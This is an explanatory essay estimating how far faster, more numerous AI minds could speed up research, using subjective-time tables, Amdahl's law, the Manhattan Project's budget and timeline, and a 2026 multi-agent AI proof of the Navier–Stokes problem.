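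Even 10,000 times human speed is far below the speed in the story. A mind that fast would have about five and a half minutes to think about each frame of a 30-frame-per-second video, compared with ten years there.

### A day that lasts 27 years

Subjective time is the amount of thinking a sped-up mind gets through, expressed as the time a human would need for it.

| Speed compared with a human | Subjective time in one calendar day | Subjective time while a cup falls one metre | Calendar time for 40 subjective years |
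|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 days | 4.5 seconds | 4 years |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 years | 7.5 minutes | 15 days |
| 10,000 times | 27 years | 75 minutes | 35 hours |

The figures for one calendar day understate the difference if the fast mind never needs rest. At 10,000 times human speed, it could do 240,000 hours of work in a day. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would need 120 years to do the same amount.

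In *On the potential of superfast minds*, Milan (2024) quotes Bostrom's description of life at this speed. The fast mind reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. When a friend drops a teacup, it has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap before the cup lands. Bostrom says the fall would seem to last several hours, which is a little too long, because even three hours would require a drop of nearly six metres.

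In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines an economy of "ems", software copies of particular human brains, that typically run at about 1,000 times human speed. He explained on Future Thinkers' *FTP030* that he chose this speed because he expects the em economy to double about once a month and jobs to change at a similar pace, so an em that wants to practise one profession for a century has to fit the century into a month.

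The physical world seems large and slow to an em at that speed. An hour's journey across a city feels like six weeks. Ems who live more than 15 kilometres apart notice delays when they meet in virtual reality, because light takes 50 millionths of a second to travel that far, which feels like a twentieth of a second. At 10,000 times human speed, they would notice delays beyond 1.5 kilometres. An em that wanted a body it could control naturally would need one about a millimetre tall, and would find gravity weak and the wind strong. A program that runs for one second on an ordinary computer would seem to take 17 minutes, and Hanson expects ems to use far less software that has to run one step at a time.

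A fast mind does years of thinking in a day, but it gets only a day's worth of news in that time and has to wait for any work that cannot be sped up. Hanson thinks the speed of ems (emulated human brains) would not, by itself, do much for economic growth.

He also expects ems to become mentally inflexible within a few subjective centuries, as old people can. At 10,000 times human speed, three centuries pass in 11 days. The operator could go back to an earlier copy, but that copy would lack everything the em had learned since. In Yudkowsky's story this problem doesn't come up, because new people keep being born. An AI that wasn't modelled on a brain might not have the problem either, but nobody has run a mind that long to find out.

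### One fast mind or 10,000 ordinary ones

Running an emulated mind twice as fast takes about twice as much computing power but roughly the same memory, according to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. The computing power for one mind at 10,000 times human speed could therefore run about 10,000 minds at human speed, given enough extra memory. The better choice depends on whether the work is parallel, with parts that can be done at the same time, or serial, with each step needing the result of the one before.

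Checking 10,000 unrelated proofs is parallel work. If each proof takes a person a day, 10,000 people finish in a day, and so does one mind running 10,000 times faster. But if a single proof has 3,650 steps, and each step takes a person a day and depends on the one before, one person needs ten years. A team of 10,000 needs about as long, because nobody can start a step until the previous one is finished, while the fast mind needs under nine hours.

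Most projects are a mixture. If a fraction s of the work is serial and N people share the rest perfectly, the speed-up compared with one person is:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

10,000 people finish a project about 99 times faster than one person if 1% of the work has to be done in sequence, and about ten times faster if 10% does. One mind running at 10,000 times human speed does the thinking for either project 10,000 times faster.

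A large team can partly get around this by working ahead. Suppose each step of a serial task has only two possible results. The team can then prepare for every combination of results, and 8,191 people are enough to work on 13 steps at once. That makes the team 13 times faster than one person, far short of 10,000 times. In research, people often can't list the possible results of a step in advance.

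In Hanson's economy of ems (emulated human minds), managers and programmers run fast because they have to keep many connected tasks in view. A single very fast em, or a small team, might spend a subjective lifetime building one piece of software. Slower ems each do fewer tasks but do them better.

### Whether speed can replace quality

The physicist David Deutsch thinks humans could understand anything a superintelligence could. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his answer to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up for it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He similarly argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that humans and AGIs have the same range. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected to the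 assumption that people can extend the speed and memory of a human brain at will.

The weak form of Deutsch's claim, that a human can carry out any computation step by step, is true but has little practical use. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, does around 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces. A person doing one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years to produce one word, and nearly eight months at 10,000 times that speed. The person would also have to store the parameters, which would fill 200 million pages at 500 to a page.

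Mistakes wouldn't necessarily stop a person from imitating a computer. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one reader said that humans are too inaccurate to do this, and another replied that the computation could be set up to tolerate errors. One simple way is to repeat each operation. If a person gets 5% of operations wrong at random, doing each one 31 times and taking the majority answer would probably get all 200 billion right, but it would take 31 times as long.

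Understanding is a bigger obstacle. A reader of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* wrote that in kindergarten he could have performed any computational operation, but wouldn't have known why he was doing it or been able to work out a step again if he forgot it. Being able to follow any list of instructions doesn't prove Deutsch's stronger claim that humans can understand any explanation.

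Someone also has to find the right instructions. One participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion imagined giving a monkey an extremely fast computer. The monkey might want unlimited bananas but have no idea how to use the computer to get them. A person would do better, but could still fail to think of a useful program. Speed helps pure trial and error surprisingly little. If a solution consists of a series of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the number of possibilities, so a mind that tries them one by one at 10,000 times human speed can handle only about 13 more choices than a human in the same time.

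The rough formula that links IQ to the chance of solving a problem gives a more generous answer. If a mind about 110 IQ points higher would have an even chance of solving a problem in one attempt, 10,000 independent attempts would also give an even chance. But one mind's attempts are unlikely to be independent, because it brings the same habits to each.

A better method can help more than a large speed-up. Sorting a list of a million items by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, whereas a good method takes about 20 million. A slow mind that knows the good method would therefore finish before a mind 10,000 times faster that compares every pair. But ordinary humans invented the good sorting methods, so a fast mind of human ability could probably invent them too if it spent some of its extra time looking. Speed can make up for lower quality of thought when a series of ordinary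 insights is enough to find the better method.

The effect of speed is less clear when the thinker has to hold many ideas in mind at once. People can actively juggle only about four or five pieces of information, and writing things down helps only partly. One participant in the same discussion suggested that the brain might compare these pieces in every possible order. If so, going from five pieces to nine would take about 3,000 times as many comparisons, which a mind running 10,000 times faster could make without taking longer. But somebody would have to redesign the mind to use its speed that way, much as Vinge's dog would need rewiring before the extra years helped it.

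## A Manhattan Project running faster than real time

An organisation of fast minds has to wait for the physical world just as a single fast mind does, and how long it waits depends on the job. Most of the work in the original Manhattan Project was building and running factories.

### Where the people and the money went

An atomic bomb needs one of two materials that are very hard to get. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and has the same chemistry as the rest, so a plant has to separate it by its slightly lower weight. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so people have to make it in reactors. The project separated uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and made plutonium at Hanford in Washington state, while scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs.

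According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), the US Department of Energy's official history, President Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December 1942. The United States dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima 952 days later, or just over 31 months. Gosling puts the cost at about $2.2 billion, which seems to include spending in 1946. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945 and breaks it down by site.

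| Site or purpose | Spending to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (uranium) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Raw materials, heavy water and government overhead | $167 million | 9% |

The workforce was even more lopsided. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) takes its numbers from a once-secret staffing report. The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, of whom a couple of thousand at most, under 2%, worked at Los Alamos. The peak also understates how many people it took, because workers kept leaving. About a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford left each month, some because they were ill or disliked the conditions, others because they were fired for not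 turning up. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended.

In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) argues that the bomb was more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Nearly three-quarters of the money went on building the plants and other one-off costs, and about a quarter on running the plants. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

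Germany's wartime nuclear programme supports this. Its scientists made mistakes, but according to Wellerstein their understanding was not very far behind. They never came close to a bomb because Germany never moved from laboratory work to industrial production. A German physicist with an IQ of 200 might have corrected the mistakes, but Germany would still have needed something like Oak Ridge.

### How much of the time was thinking

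Gosling's chronology shows how long each of the main jobs took, but the jobs overlapped, so we can't simply add the months of thinking to the months of building.

| Job | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the bombs at Los Alamos | April 1943 | March 1945 | 23 |
| Building the Y-12 uranium plant, until its first four units ran together | February 1943 | April 1944 | 14 |
| Building the first reactor at Hanford | August 1943 | September 1944 | 13 |
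| Building the K-25 uranium plant, until it began production | September 1943 | March 1945 | 18 |
| From the first plutonium at Los Alamos to the first bomb test | February 1945 | July 1945 | 5 |

Design took longest, but Los Alamos finished it before the materials were ready. The laboratory settled the design of the uranium bomb in February 1945 and approved the plutonium design in March, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Bomb Design*. Plutonium began to arrive in quantity only in May. In mid-1944, when the project was spending $100 million a month, it was still far from clear that the plants could produce enough of either material before the war ended, according to another Department of Energy history. If both designs had been complete when Los Alamos opened, the uranium bomb would probably have been ready no sooner, and the plutonium bomb perhaps a month or two sooner.

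Faster thinking would have helped more in the factories, where engineers lost months to unforeseen problems. Y-12 used enormous magnets to separate uranium, and to save time the project built it at full size without the usual small trial plant. When the first unit started up in late 1943, its vacuum tanks leaked and shifted, its welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had to shut the unit down. The first four units ran together in April 1944, four months late. Engineers with a few more subjective years might have caught some of these problems on paper, though people often discover problems like rust in cooling oil by running the machine.

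Poor communication also delayed the project. In January 1943, Vannevar Bush, the government's head of wartime research, was encouraging the physicist Philip Abelson's work on another way to separate uranium. Oppenheimer told Groves about the work only in April 1944. Groves ordered a plant in June, and it started operating in March 1945. An organisation whose members shared what they knew might have had that plant a year earlier, even if they thought no faster.

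A larger share of the four years before Roosevelt's approval went to thinking, and a lot went to waiting for officials. German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about a possible bomb in August 1939, but the letter didn't reach him for more than two months. Committees then produced reports for two more years. But even this period included slow physical work, such as making enough plutonium to study and building the pile of uranium and graphite in which Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction.

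### The speed-up formula

Suppose that a share p of a project's time goes on work that an AI can do s times faster, and that the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and it has the same structure as the formula for dividing work among a team. With s = 100 and p = 0.5, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. With p = 0.9, it is 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9. An infinitely fast AI would do only slightly better, because the speed-up cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p).

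Applied to a project that originally takes 952 days, the formula gives these results.

| Share that speeds up (p) | Total speed-up at s = 100 | Limit for an infinitely fast AI | Length of the project at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 25 months |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 16 months |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 | 3.4 months |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 | 19 days |
| 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 | 10 days |

A Manhattan Project that finishes in a week would have to run 136 times faster than the real one, which took 952 days. That is possible only if fewer than seven of those days are spent on work that an AI cannot speed up, and Y-12 alone took 14 months to build. The comparison therefore fits a problem of similar difficulty that needs almost no building, but not an actual atomic bomb, unless the AI already controls factories that can build much faster than people did in 1943.

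Much smaller speed-ups can still change history. Suppose everything between the discovery of fission and Roosevelt's approval, including the decisions, had gone 100 times faster, but building the bomb had still taken 31 months. The total would have fallen from nearly 80 months to about 32, only 2.5 times faster, but the United States would have had a bomb in August 1941, four months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. This assumes that a country at peace would have paid for the plants, which is doubtful.

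The formula also assumes that thinking and waiting happen one after the other. When they overlap, as they did at Los Alamos, faster thinking may save no time. The formula holds the physical work fixed too, although better thinking can shorten it, for example by choosing the right design for a plant the first time. An estimate for a superintelligence should therefore consider how much of the waiting is unavoidable, not just how long people waited last time.

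### Tasks that wait and tasks that don't

Mathematics and software have the highest p of any major kind of work. A mathematician needs no new materials, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. A programmer can test most code within minutes. Genewein and colleagues list what the strongest AI systems achieved in 2026 at steep computing costs, and nearly all of it is mathematics or software. The systems translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, found and drafted repairs for almost a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system, and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

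Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its staff ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If coding were a single project, an eightfold speed-up would require p to be at least 0.875, even if the AI's part took no time. But the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, since a program can grow quickly without getting much better, and some of the extra code may be work nobody would have bothered with before.

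Biology with living cells is at the other end. Suppose a biologist spends a day designing an experiment, two weeks growing cells and a day analysing the results. Only two of the 16 days are spent thinking, so p is 0.125. An AI that does the thinking 100 times faster finishes each round in just over 14 days, a speed-up of 1.14. Testing whether a drug prevents disease over five years has an even lower p, since the trial has to run for five years.

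Manufacturing also has a low p. *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that an assembly-line worker, however clever, can't go any faster than the line, and that a skilled crane operator is limited by the crane. The same goes for some office work, such as answering customer calls, where the worker can talk only as fast as the customers do.

Any of these shares can change. A laboratory can run a thousand experiments at once instead of one after another, and a good enough simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins that biologists used to determine through months of laboratory work. This turned a task with a low p into one with a high p. But AlphaFold needed a large stock of experimental results to learn from, and many parts of biology have nothing comparable.

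### DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues use an organisation much larger than Los Alamos as their test for superintelligence. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem, with the technology and knowledge of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform such a group on virtually any task, and would do it in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 years of expert work, compared with fewer than 5,000 years at Los Alamos, even if it had been at full size from the start.

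Comparing an AI with a group of people avoids a practical problem. One AI may consist of millions of copies working at the same time, as today's language models do, so it is hard to say whether it counts as an individual or a crowd. That question doesn't need an answer if the AI has to beat the best that any well-coordinated group of people can do. It also doesn't matter whether the group would succeed through teamwork or because one member was brilliant.

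The 2010 date also keeps the standard from rising as better tools make people more capable. Without a fixed date, a group of humans could, in the extreme case, match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

They considered a stricter test, under which an AI is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to the results. They decided against it partly because people with AI assistants may become much more capable, which would make the test very hard to pass. They also worried that the test would imply humans are obsolete, when humans would still have to decide which results are useful to them.

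The time limit makes their main test harder than it looks. To finish in a tenth of the time, an AI has to speed up at least 90% of the work. If the experts spend more than one of their ten years waiting for buildings to go up or cells to grow, an AI can't pass the test, however intelligent it is, unless it shortens the wait. Genewein and colleagues leave progress in robotics out of their forecasts, so their test makes most sense for intellectual work. They offer the numbers as an illustration, not a sharp threshold.

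They think AI could pass such a test mostly because of six advantages of digital minds, each of which grows as computers improve. Three are faster input and output, faster internal processing, and the ability to move from one computer to another, possibly while running. The other three are copying, shared experience, and memory, which would clearly have been valuable to the Manhattan Project.

Copying an AI reproduces everything it has learned as well as its code. The Manhattan Project had to hire and train almost 5,000 people to operate and maintain the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, and keep replacing operators who left. An organisation of AIs could train one operator and copy it 5,000 times. It could also pause copies it didn't need and restart them later without any loss of memory.

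Copies of an AI can share experience, so many can learn from what happens to one. An AI's inputs and outputs leave a record that others can replay, and identical copies can even combine the adjustments each one makes while learning. People, in contrast, have to put what they know into words that others then have to read and understand. Sharing experience also has a limit, because a record of someone else's decisions doesn't always contain enough information to learn how to decide well.

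A larger memory would let one mind keep track of far more of the project. According to Wellerstein, patent officers had examined over 8,500 technical reports and 6,300 notebooks from the project by the end of 1946. No scientist could have known what was in all of them, but language models already memorise large parts of the internet. Minds with that kind of memory might have noticed Abelson's work earlier, if the project's secrecy rules had let them see it.

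Digital minds also have some disadvantages. Genewein and colleagues note that brain-like analogue hardware could in principle use less energy. They also cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep ideas because they communicate slowly and so have to summarise. A machine that can exchange everything may never have to summarise. Today's models do seem to pick up human ideas from human writing, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

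### A country of geniuses

The best-known picture of AI as an organisation is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei assumed that the computers used to train a powerful model could later run millions of copies of it. Each copy would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

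In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei gave a more definite number, asking readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thought powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further off. Fortune (2026) reports his view that a country of such people might be the most serious threat to national security in a century.

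The country combines quality, speed and numbers. At 10 to 100 times human speed, its 50 million members would do as much thinking as 500 million to five billion people, not counting their greater ability. Los Alamos had about 2,000 people, so the country would have 25,000 times as many.

If that country had existed in 1943, it would still have needed Oak Ridge. Amodei accepts this kind of limit. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes a passage in which he compares intelligence to the pilots of an air force. More pilots don't help much when there are no planes left for them to fly. He therefore proposes asking how much a little more intelligence helps with a given task, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", and which other things run short when intelligence is plentiful.

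He names several such things. Cells, animals and machinery work at their own pace. Data may be missing, and a brilliant physicist cannot settle a question that needs a particle accelerator nobody has built. Some systems are so chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. People impose limits through laws, safety trials and reluctance to change. The laws of physics impose limits too. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* concludes that a powerful AI would have to search for a cure for cancer or a way to make a room-temperature superconductor, as people do, rather than simply knowing the answer.

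Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time. He rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days and the idea that physical and social limits would leave it with little to add. This middle position seems right for the projects in the tables above, where an AI that is 100 times faster speeds up one project by a factor of 1.25 and another by a factor of 91. It is less useful for predicting the speedup on any particular project, which depends on how much of the waiting an AI can avoid.

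In a later essay, from 2026, Amodei calls the evidence of AI's power undeniable. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how serious a risk leading models pose to computer security. Breaking into computers has a very high p because an attacker can find a weakness, write the attack and test it entirely on a computer. Amodei believes that biological risks may soon follow. By his own account of the limits, anyone trying to make a biological weapon would also face slow laboratory work, which an AI's advice could reduce but not remove.

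Some readers thought Amodei was too conservative. In the forum discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter said that Amodei seemed to imagine five to ten years with a million AIs a bit smarter than the smartest humans and perhaps 100 times faster. The commenter saw no argument for why progress should stop there, when AIs could go on to become radically smarter, faster and more numerous. Amodei addresses this in a footnote to the essay. He thinks powerful AI will probably help build even more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because intelligence has diminishing returns. This answers the objection for work that has to wait for things to happen in the outside world, but it is a weaker answer for much of AI research, which is software and doesn't have to wait.

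### What another million copies would add

The number of copies could grow very quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if recent trends continued for another decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion. There could then be ten billion copies for each AI running today, which is more than the number of people. If spending stayed flat and only hardware and software improved, a more cautious assumption, the cost of a fixed piece of AI work would fall by a factor of four each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. However, more advanced models may each need far more computing power, which would offset part of the gain.

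Running more copies of an AI does not produce proportionally more progress. *Intermediate Superintelligence* predicts that a million copies of an AI as gifted as Einstein, working on one project, would do better than one Einstein, but that after a certain point most of them would be doing routine work or waiting for the results of experiments. They also couldn't make a million separate breakthroughs if the field had only a few within reach, and they would share the same blind spots.

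Coordination also gets harder as a team grows. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, a team of 1,000 has about half a million, and a team of a million has about 500 billion. Organisations deal with this by dividing people into departments, but then important information can get stuck in one of them, as Abelson's did.

The essay's reply is that AIs could coordinate in ways that people cannot. When a human project depends on one expert, everyone else has to wait for them. An AI project could copy the expert, including the memories that make it useful. Copies might also exchange memories directly instead of writing reports. They wouldn't get tired or ill, and if people managed to align them properly, they wouldn't play office politics or hide their mistakes. The essay's guess is that these advantages together might make AIs several times more productive than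 people of equal intelligence and experience.

Much of the advantage in coordination depends on the last condition in the list, alignment. A million copies that all want the project to succeed can trust each other's reports. If they are only partly aligned, people may have to restrict what the copies say to each other and check their work.

If the reply is right, returns diminish less sharply, but they still diminish. If the speed of thinking on a project grows with the square root of the number of copies, 10,000 copies make the thinking 100 times faster, and it takes a million to make it 1,000 times faster. If the copies coordinate so well that speed grows with the 0.8th power of their number, 10,000 copies make the thinking about 1,600 times faster. Both exponents are guesses, because nobody has measured the right one for AIs.

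Better coordination among the 10,000 copies matters more when less of the project is physical work. If 10% is physical, better coordination raises the total speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9. If 0.1% is physical, the total rises from 91 to more than 600, and a 31-month project would take about a day and a half instead of ten days.

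## Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, OpenAI had about 10,000 AI agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, and they had a proof within four days. Almost none of the work had to wait for experiments or other physical processes, so the run is close to a real example of a research project that takes days instead of years. OpenAI also published enough figures for a rough estimate of how much work the agents did.

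### The question and the answer

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For a fluid that keeps its volume, as water very nearly does, the equations are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The first equation is Newton's second law. Its left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and its right side adds up friction, pressure and the outside force. The second equation requires the fluid's volume to stay constant.

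Moving fluid can gather its energy into smaller and faster swirls, while friction spreads the energy out. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains that nobody could prove which effect dominates. Jean Leray showed in 1934 that a flow that starts smoothly stays smooth for at least a short time. After that, the speed somewhere in the fluid might become infinite within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. No real fluid can reach infinite speed, so a blow-up would mean that the equations, which treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules, had stopped describing it.

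In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official description has four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. Statements A and B are that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in endless space (A) or in a box that repeats in every direction (B). Statements C and D are that a flow, possibly under a smooth outside force, can break down in those same two settings. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims to prove both C and D.

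In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inward and stretches. According to *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026), a more readable account by two mathematicians in Shanghai, the vortex's top speed grows slightly faster than one over the square root of the time left before the blowup. When the time left falls by a factor of 100, the speed rises about tenfold, while the core of the vortex becomes about ten times narrower and nearly ten times shorter. The core then contains about a thousandth as much fluid, moving ten times as fast, so it has about a tenth of the energy. This is why the energy stays finite even though the speed grows without limit.

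Such a vortex doesn't satisfy the equations on its own, because it lacks some of the momentum it needs. The proof adds rapid ripples whose average effect supplies the missing momentum. Each round of corrections leaves a smaller error, and after infinitely many rounds only a smooth force remains.

Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* notes that most experts write the problem without that force, because they assumed it made no difference, and that some may call the proof a loophole. The proof answers the prize question as written but does not resolve statements A and B, which have no force, as *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out.

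### How the run went

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August, which it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its leading public model. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They decided to try the new model on all the open ones and a few other hard problems.

The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The researchers divided them into groups of different sizes, and agents in the same group could message each other. For Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on statements A and B and others on C and D, so the run covered both possible answers.

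The researchers also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, proved that a flow under these equations can blow up even with no outside force. This surprised the researchers, who now thought Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium Prize Problems and gave them the Euler proof.

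During the run, a further-trained version of the model became available, and the researchers switched the agents to it. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups. The group that found the proof had received some of these ideas and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

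GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step, and verifying it. By the speed-up formula, an instant search would have made the whole 105-hour process only about six times faster, unless the Lean step sped up too.

An early report in Scientific American mentioned a single prompt. By OpenAI's own account, people did much more than that:

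- They chose the problems, including the easier ones, and gave different versions to different groups.
- They asked the groups to take different approaches.
- They decided after the Euler result to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, moved the agents and gave them the Euler proof.
- They switched the agents to the newer model.
- They used Codex to pool ideas from the groups.
- They had another model check the finished proof in Lean.

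A research manager makes decisions like these. OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, which suggests that people supplied little of the mathematics. But the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper itself acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together.

### How much work it was

The table gives upper limits for the two runs, with a working year of 2,000 hours. All the totals are rough.

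| | Euler | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | nearly 100 | about 10,000 |
| Hours | about 50 | up to 88 |
| Agent-hours | 5,000 | 880,000 |
| Working years | 2.5 | 440 |

The agents on Navier–Stokes probably put in well under 440 working years, because the 88 hours are counted from the launch of the whole effort and many agents joined later. If all 10,000 had joined after 50 hours, they would have put in 380,000 agent-hours, or 190 working years. Los Alamos put in somewhat under 5,000 working years.

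The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model writes. Spread over 880,000 agent-hours, that is about 41 tokens, or 31 words, a second for each agent, roughly 12 times the pace of speech. Over 380,000 agent-hours, it would be nearly 30 times the pace of speech.

We can't tell from either figure how long people would have needed. Many agents probably repeated each other's work or followed ideas that failed, and an expert who saw the right approach early could have skipped most of that. But if some steps needed an insight that few mathematicians would ever have had, 440 years of ordinary work might not have been enough.

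The token count is an even worse measure, because nearly all the tokens are working notes. The finished paper has 166 pages, so at 1,000 tokens a page, the agents wrote nearly 800,000 tokens for every one they published. People also do much of their thinking without words, and a mathematician can spend a month on an idea that takes a minute to say.

The 90 years since Leray's result are also a poor guide to how much time the agents saved. The mathematician Martin Hairer says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone agreed this would be the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved. Without the agents, people might have needed only a few more years.

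NPR estimates from OpenAI's public prices that the computing for the Navier–Stokes problem cost $6 million to $10 million, or about $7 to $11 per agent-hour if the agents really worked for 880,000 hours.

### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

The rumour that started the run turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working with him in a private capacity. They had spent about a year extending the work of the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, using AI models from several companies, including OpenAI.

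Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains how the Spanish pair add together an infinite series of well-behaved flows so that the sum blows up. Each flow needs only a smooth outside force, but the forces can add up to one that is too rough for the prize problem. By 22 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-checked proof of a blow-up with a smooth force, but only for the Euler equations. They published it just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologised for the writing and called one of the papers "AI slop".

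Buckmaster said that OpenAI had pushed them into publishing early. He questioned whether it had taken its research direction from their work, and raised the possibility that their private drafts in Codex had played a part. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), he alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because he worked for a competitor. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", and Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* reports that he specifically denied asking for Alpöge's removal.

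OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody looked up their data. It says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the forced Euler problem.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the two approaches appear to be different. Lei and Ren's comparison supports him on the details. The earlier proofs amplify finer and finer layers of ripples, each using the flow built so far, while OpenAI's ripples supply momentum to a collapsing vortex. The European Mathematical Society still considers OpenAI's strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and their colleague Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. These views are compatible, because two proofs can both exploit the outside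 force but do so in different ways.

The dispute also affects how much we can learn about AI from the run. Even if nothing leaked, OpenAI learned from the rumour that a solution might be within reach, and published papers suggested a promising approach. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had to find that approach without knowing whether it would work.

### Which advantage did the work

To measure each advantage separately, somebody would have to repeat the run with fewer agents, with an older model, or without people redirecting it. Indirect evidence suggests that the stronger model mattered most. The Euler run took at most 5,000 agent-hours, about what a few people work in a year, and it answered a question that experts had been studying for decades. That is too little labour for the number of agents alone to explain the result.

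The number of agents probably mattered more for Navier–Stokes, which took up to 176 times as many agent-hours. One agent working day and night would need a century to put in 880,000 hours. But nobody knows whether the proof needed all that work, or whether 1,000 agents would have found it a week later. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about three an hour each, and wrote some 48,000 tokens for every message, so they seem to have spent most of their effort working separately.

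The agents' speed mainly shortened the run. At the pace of speech, it would have taken about six weeks, which would still be astonishingly fast for a problem this old.

Human direction is the hardest part to assess. About 170 billion of the effort's roughly 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. That work produced the Euler proof, but OpenAI announced no Millennium Prize solution from it that day, so people clearly helped by moving agents to the right problem. The agents might have made the same choice if asked.

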